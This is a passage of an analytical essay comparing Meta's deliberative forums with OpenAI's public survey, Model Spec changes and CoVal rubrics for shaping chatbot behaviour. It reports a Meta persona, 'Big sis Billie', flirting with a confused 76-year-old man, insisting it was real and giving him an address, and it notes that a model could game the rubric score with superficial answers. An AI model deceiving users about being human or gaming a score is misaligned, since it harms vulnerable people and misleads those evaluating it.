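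The October Spec keeps this restriction among the rules that nobody can override. It applies even when a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may offer general arguments and information relevant to his interests, but it should not tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

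OpenAI's reason for rejecting the proposal is sensible, since participants were judging individual answers and had no reason to think about mass campaigns. But participants judged all the prompts this way, including those behind the changes OpenAI adopted.

The second proposal would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it, and OpenAI had already said it was exploring the idea after requests from users and developers. OpenAI deferred the change, saying it needed more research and product work to do this responsibly. The October Spec still barred models from writing erotica except in contexts such as science, history or art.

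OpenAI's plans then changed twice. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported in October that the company would allow erotica for verified adults. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI could relax its restrictions because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". By March 2026 the company had backed away from the plan, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. The law professor Gus Hurwitz saw the retreat as a business decision to avoid alarming investors.

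If Ji is right, the public pushed OpenAI both toward and away from allowing erotica. Survey participants supported it when they judged it on its own, but public pressure went against it once people were thinking about children and mental health. OpenAI had listed as a limitation of the survey that participants considered erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance on a chatbot.

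New wording in the Spec also doesn't change ChatGPT immediately. OpenAI says the document usually describes how it wants its models to behave up to three months ahead, and that they do not yet follow it fully. Many revisions come from sources other than public surveys, such as new products and changes in safety policy. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users under 18 that drew on expert guidance.

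### Can people's own criteria predict what they prefer?

The rankings show which answers people liked, and the criteria they rated can help explain why. In January 2026 OpenAI released these criteria as a dataset called CoVal, short for "crowd-originated, values-aware rubrics". Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (*CoVal*, 2026) removed unclear or irrelevant entries, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Each prompt's rubric is its list of rated criteria.

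Participants often wanted incompatible things. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model include relevant Islamic context, and another was that it avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The full dataset includes both. A shorter version, CoVal-core, includes neither, because it keeps only up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. This makes CoVal-core easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

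They also used the criteria to score answers. In the full version, an answer earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^¼

They add up the points and divide by the highest possible score for that prompt. Meeting a criterion with a negative rating lowers the score. Because of the fourth root, a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. Each criterion that a participant added has only one rating, because other participants could not see it. The formula therefore favours the criteria that OpenAI supplied.

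Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. They used a language model to write two new versions of the answer that the original participants had liked best. One version incorporated up to three of the criteria, and the other was meant only to be clearer and more helpful. Participants then ranked both versions and the original.

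When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scored one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The result was similar for returning and new participants, so the criteria did not reflect only the tastes of the people who wrote them. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, matching it on about three-quarters of pairs. This would be expected if people disagree, because no single score can match everyone's choices, and averaging removes some of the individual variation.

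A little over 60% is a modest result, but the test was fairly hard because all three answers were versions of one that people already liked. Larger differences in score predicted people's choices more reliably. The four original answers varied more, but the scores matched the group's ranking on only 61% of pairs for the full version and 58% for CoVal-core.

Those last figures are somewhat hard to reconcile with the 80% agreement that OpenAI reported in August. It would be odd if the Spec predicted people's rankings much better than the criteria people had rated for the same prompts. OpenAI may have measured agreement differently in the two studies. The Model Spec Ranker may also have done well because it had learned what people tend to like, while the CoVal score only checks an answer against a list of criteria.

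Hitzig and colleagues also tested five models from the GPT-5 family, and all scored well above 50%. On CoVal-core, this means they generally met about two of the four criteria. An internal version that complied more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. Hitzig and colleagues warn against treating the score as a general measure of quality, because a model trained to maximise it might produce long answers that address each criterion superficially. They present CoVal mainly as a tool for research and for diagnosing model behaviour. Two months after CoVal's release, OpenAI said it was investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to shape its models.

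## How do the two approaches compare on representation, deliberation and influence?

Meta's forum had more representative samples than OpenAI's survey and gave people time to discuss their views. Neither company let participants decide anything. OpenAI's survey led to changes that outsiders can find in a published document, while Meta describes the forum's influence only in general terms.

| | Meta's 2023 forum | OpenAI's 2023 grants | OpenAI's 2025 survey |
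|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,545 adults from YouGov panels in four countries | At least 500 people per team, across ten teams | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries |
| What they judged | 38 general proposals | Scenarios, statements or policies, depending on the team | Four answers to each prompt, plus criteria for a good answer |
| Did they talk to each other? | Yes, in small groups | In some projects | No |
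| Who analysed the results | Stanford, with the Behavioral Insights Team analysing some discussions | The ten teams | OpenAI |
| What came out publicly | Results by country, including the control group's | Team reports and OpenAI's review | A summary, the participants' responses, and the changes OpenAI adopted or declined |
| What the company did next | Says the findings shaped notifications, memory and default behaviour | Formed its Collective Alignment team and ran pilots | Changed wording in the Model Spec |

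### How democratic were they?

OpenAI defines a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group deliberates and then reaches a decision transparently. It wrote this definition for grant applicants and never said that its own survey would meet it. But the definition is still a fair test of the survey, because OpenAI says that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

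The forum did best on representation. Each of its four samples was meant to represent a national population, although only volunteers took part. OpenAI's survey had no such aim. About a third of its participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 people for each of the other 18 countries. The participants were varied, but so few people can't show what the public in Kenya or Japan wants. Most of OpenAI's grant teams struggled to reach people with little internet access.

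The forum and some of the grant projects involved real deliberation, but the survey did not. OpenAI lists this as a limitation and says better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate.

None of the three projects gave participants the final decision. Forum participants rated proposals privately, and Meta chose what to do with the ratings. Some grant teams held votes, but OpenAI had said beforehand that the results would not be binding. Survey participants never saw the rule changes OpenAI drew from their answers. OpenAI was more open about its decisions, since it explained why it declined two popular proposals. Meta's account of the forum mentions no preference that Meta rejected.

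### What does deliberation add to a survey?

The forum's first survey roughly shows what Meta would have learned without the deliberation. Before the forum, 43.7% of American participants favoured using past conversations without telling the user, and 35.7% opposed it. Afterwards, 34.0% favoured it and 51.8% opposed it. Spanish opinion also shifted from net support to net opposition. The control group moved in the same direction, but participants moved significantly further in both countries.

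Spanish participants also reversed their view of humanlike chatbots. In the first survey, 37.7% wanted chatbots to be humanlike and 41.1% did not. In the second, 53.7% did and 33.2% did not. Chang and colleagues published no control comparison for this question, but they did for a similar proposal to make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed. Spanish support for this proposal rose from 45.9% to 61.5%, and its average rating rose by 0.696 points more than in the control group, a significant difference. The forum therefore probably caused some of the Spanish shift.

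Germans moved the other way on the same question. Before the forum, more of them favoured humanlike chatbots than opposed them (41.9% to 37.0%), but afterwards more opposed them than favoured them (45.4% to 39.6%). This reversal is less certain, because neither of the two related proposals shows a significant difference from the German control group. Still, it is some evidence that a weekend of talking about AI doesn't simply make people keener on it.

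Reversals like these were not typical. Stanford's tables give the share in favour of 36 proposals in each of four countries, or 144 results. Support crossed the 50% line in 22 of them, so in about 85% of cases a survey alone would have given the same answer about whether a majority was in favour. Some of the 22 crossings were narrow. Brazilian support for keeping task-based chatbots to their task, for example, rose from 49.9% to 51.9%. In seven of the 22, the change in average rating also differed significantly from the control group's. Counting only majority reversals misses some important changes, including the one on secret memory, which never had majority support.

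It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from discussion, since participants read a briefing and heard from experts too. In the later experiment, chatting with an AI model for ten minutes moved Americans' average opinion in similar directions. OpenAI might therefore get part of the benefit cheaply by showing survey participants the arguments on each side before they rank answers.

Deliberation would have been most useful for the two proposals that OpenAI declined, on tailored political content and erotica. If participants had still wanted looser rules after hearing OpenAI's concerns about manipulation and children's safety, OpenAI would have needed a better reason to overrule them. If they had changed their minds, OpenAI's decision would have conflicted much less with their views. Because the survey included no deliberation, OpenAI had to guess what people would have thought with more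 information, and its guess favoured its existing rules.

### The case for ranking specific answers

The best argument for OpenAI's method is that general proposals are hard to turn into model behaviour. Majorities in all four countries in Meta's forum wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default, but an engineer can't tell from this whether a chatbot should write a joke about the Pope. Someone at Meta has to decide what counts as offensive, and that person's judgement may matter more than the forum's. Some participants also supported conflicting proposals, for example on romance.

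Rankings of specific answers leave less room for this. OpenAI could test an amended rule against the choices people had already made, and developers can use a rubric to score a new answer directly. Neither test is perfect, but Meta has no obvious equivalent way to check whether a chatbot follows the forum's principles.

Answers to general proposals, such as views about consent, may stay useful for longer than rankings of GPT-4o's answers.

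Some of the forum's proposals were also concrete enough for a company to build, such as a notice that a chatbot remembers past conversations or a button that deletes them. OpenAI's method would have struggled to cover these choices, because people can't tell from four sample answers what a company has stored about them. Rankings, too, need interpretation, and OpenAI concedes that inferring a general rule from people's choices is "not an exact science".

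The forum's method therefore seems better for deciding what a product may do with people's data or what kinds of relationships it should offer, while rankings seem better for deciding how a chatbot should answer a particular kind of request. A company could combine the two methods by having people deliberate about a rule and then rank answers written to follow it.

### Can the results be compared?

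OpenAI's 80% agreement is the average match between people's rankings and a model's, whereas the forum's approval figures are the share of people who rated a proposal above the midpoint. For example, 78.0% of Americans rated memory with notice and deletion rights above the midpoint.

If OpenAI counted agreement by comparing pairs of answers, an average of 80% agreement with the Model Spec Ranker could reflect different patterns of disagreement. Everyone might rank the answers exactly as the Ranker does on four prompts out of five and in the opposite order on the fifth, or a fifth of participants might reverse the Ranker's order on every prompt while the rest match it exactly. Random rankings would agree with the Ranker about half the time, whereas an approval rating has no such baseline.

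Comparisons make more sense on topics that both companies covered, although the questions still differed. OpenAI's participants seemed more permissive about sexual and romantic content. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, while only about 37% of Meta's forum participants would let informed users do anything they like with a chatbot, including romance.

The difference more likely comes from the samples, the two years between the studies, or the questions than from deliberation making people more cautious. Deliberation can't be the main explanation because support for the romance proposal was already between 25.7% and 37.6% in the forum's first survey, before anyone deliberated, and it then rose in Germany and Spain. The questions could matter because someone can accept a chatbot that writes an erotic story and still not want it to act as a girlfriend.

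Offensive content is harder to compare. Forum participants mostly did not want assistants to give offensive answers. OpenAI reported that disagreement with the Ranker was concentrated in areas including sexual or graphic content, but this does not measure how many people wanted such content.

Meta asked whose perspectives a chatbot should use on politics. In each country, between 54.8% and 62.7% of participants wanted it to draw on the perspectives of international organisations, even where these conflict with local views. OpenAI's prompts included requests for political persuasion, and many participants were willing to let the model tailor its arguments to particular people or groups. Majorities in Meta's forum accepted personalisation with permission, but Meta did not ask them about personalised political persuasion.

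### What has Meta changed because of the forum?

When it published the results, Meta (2024) said only that its teams had been reviewing the findings to help plan future work. Its account of the forum, which it updated in March 2026, goes further. Meta says there that the forum:

- guided transparency features such as user notifications;
- informed its approach to chatbot memory;
- helped a design and product team decide that AI agents should start with a more neutral default;
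- informed its product strategy on vulnerable users.

The neutral default is the most specific of these, and it fits the majority preference for predictable, inoffensive chatbots. But Meta doesn't say what the default was before, when it changed, or what the team would have chosen without the forum. The claims about memory and vulnerable users are vaguer still. It's quite possible that the forum influenced all four, but nobody outside Meta can check.

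Meta had set itself a higher standard for its metaverse forum, promising in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) to publish the results with a response and an explanation of any actions it would take. Meta now credits that forum with a "direct role" in making mute assist, an automatic speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds, available to creators. This claim is much clearer than any Meta has made about the chatbot forum.

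OpenAI's changes are easier to trace because anyone can compare editions of the Model Spec, but readers still depend on OpenAI to say which changes came from the survey. Meta's equivalent rules for its chatbots were internal, and outsiders learned some of them only because Reuters obtained a copy.

### Romantic chatbots in Meta's internal rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters story.

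The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) found that Meta had not changed the provisions allowing romantic roleplay with adults. The rules also did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people.

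The proposals in the forum's published results did not mention children, so the clearest comparison is with the rules for adults. About three-quarters of forum participants in each country wanted developers to limit chatbots to friendly companionship. No more than 23.6% in any country wanted chatbots to be as humanlike as possible without telling the user. On both points, Meta's rules in August 2025 were looser than most participants wanted. Neither report mentions the forum or says whether the people who wrote the rules knew of its results, so this does not show that Meta considered the forum's view and rejected it.

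Two people told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed in the other direction. They said he had scolded product managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

Horwitz also describes a case that bears on how often a chatbot should disclose what it is. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, had survived a stroke in 2017 and was having bouts of confusion by early 2025. He exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta created. It flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York, and he died three days later.

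The chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the persona's name. The forum's most popular option, disclosing once at registration, would have helped someone in his condition even less. Periodic reminders, the second choice in most countries, might have helped, but probably not if the chatbot then insisted it was human.

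### Meta's later forums

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported agents remembering past conversations if there were transparency and user controls. Participants in the 2023 forum, who came from quite different countries, had set the same condition. The 2024 participants also preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones.

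Meta held its next forum, on AI agents, in November 2025 jointly with Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The 503 participants came from India and the United States. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences instead of inferring them from location or language.

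A separate forum that month was about AI wearables, such as devices that could record people nearby. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that 300 Americans and 250 Indians took part.

Meta's accounts of the 2024 forum and the shared 2025 forum describe what participants thought but name no product decision that followed.

### Who chooses the questions, and who decides?

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes the purpose, remit and outcomes of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Canning Malkin, an independent researcher, told Democracy Technologies that choosing the agenda is a matter of who holds power. She said that governments rarely approach deliberation neutrally either, so they limit what it can achieve before anyone has picked the experts or participants.

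A commentary on OpenAI's grants, also in Democracy Technologies, is harsher. It asks whether anyone would trust an oil company to fund a democratic process on regulating oil. It notes that OpenAI's suggested questions left out topics on which the company faced heavy criticism, including transparency, copyright in training data and the use of resources. It suggests that such projects may be a new form of lobbying that uses "the voice of the people" to imply that technology companies can regulate themselves.

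The complaint about questions seems to me to describe the agendas accurately, but nobody has produced the evidence about motives needed to support the lobbying charge. OpenAI told applicants that it saw the work as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute.

Meta's agendas show how a question can favour a company even when the briefing materials are unbiased. The 2024 forum asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. Meta then reported that the public in these regions broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI". Participants could reject individual proposals, but the discussion started from a product Meta wanted to build. The wearables forum was more open in this respect, since Meta lists "Who should decide the rules or norms that govern this technology?" among its guiding questions.

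The organisers accept part of the criticism. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies that it was fair to ask whether a company would use the results, but said that Meta's commitment was "very real". The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta later changed the programme in response to feedback. The lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists these changes as more disclosure of how Meta uses the results, calls to update past participants, and support for independent researchers who will study the data.

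Tyna Eloundou, a researcher on OpenAI's Collective Alignment team, was similarly modest about what the project could achieve, telling VentureBeat that many would call it a "moonshot". The reporter wondered whether it was a PR stunt, but still concluded that any effort to bring democratic processes into decisions about AI deserved applause.

Although her lab runs Meta's forums, Alice Siu responded to the reporting on Meta's chatbot rules by arguing that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" (Siu, 2025, *Let the Public Govern AI*). She wants companies to make public input a regular part of product development, and policymakers to create institutions that encourage it. Her proposals would address the problem that a company can stop consulting people whenever it likes, but not necessarily the problem that it can ignore them.

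Democracy Technologies suggests that Meta could commit to a specific response before a forum begins. Governments that consult citizens often at least agree to consider the recommendations, and voters can punish them for doing nothing. Meta's users have no such vote, so a prior commitment matters more.

Meta has already pledged to follow the decisions of its Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on whether particular posts and accounts should stay up, unless doing so would break the law. The board's broader recommendations are not binding, and Meta declined one to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister. The public could still see what the board had recommended and that Meta had refused. Meta could do the same for its forums by publishing a response to each proposal, including those it rejects.
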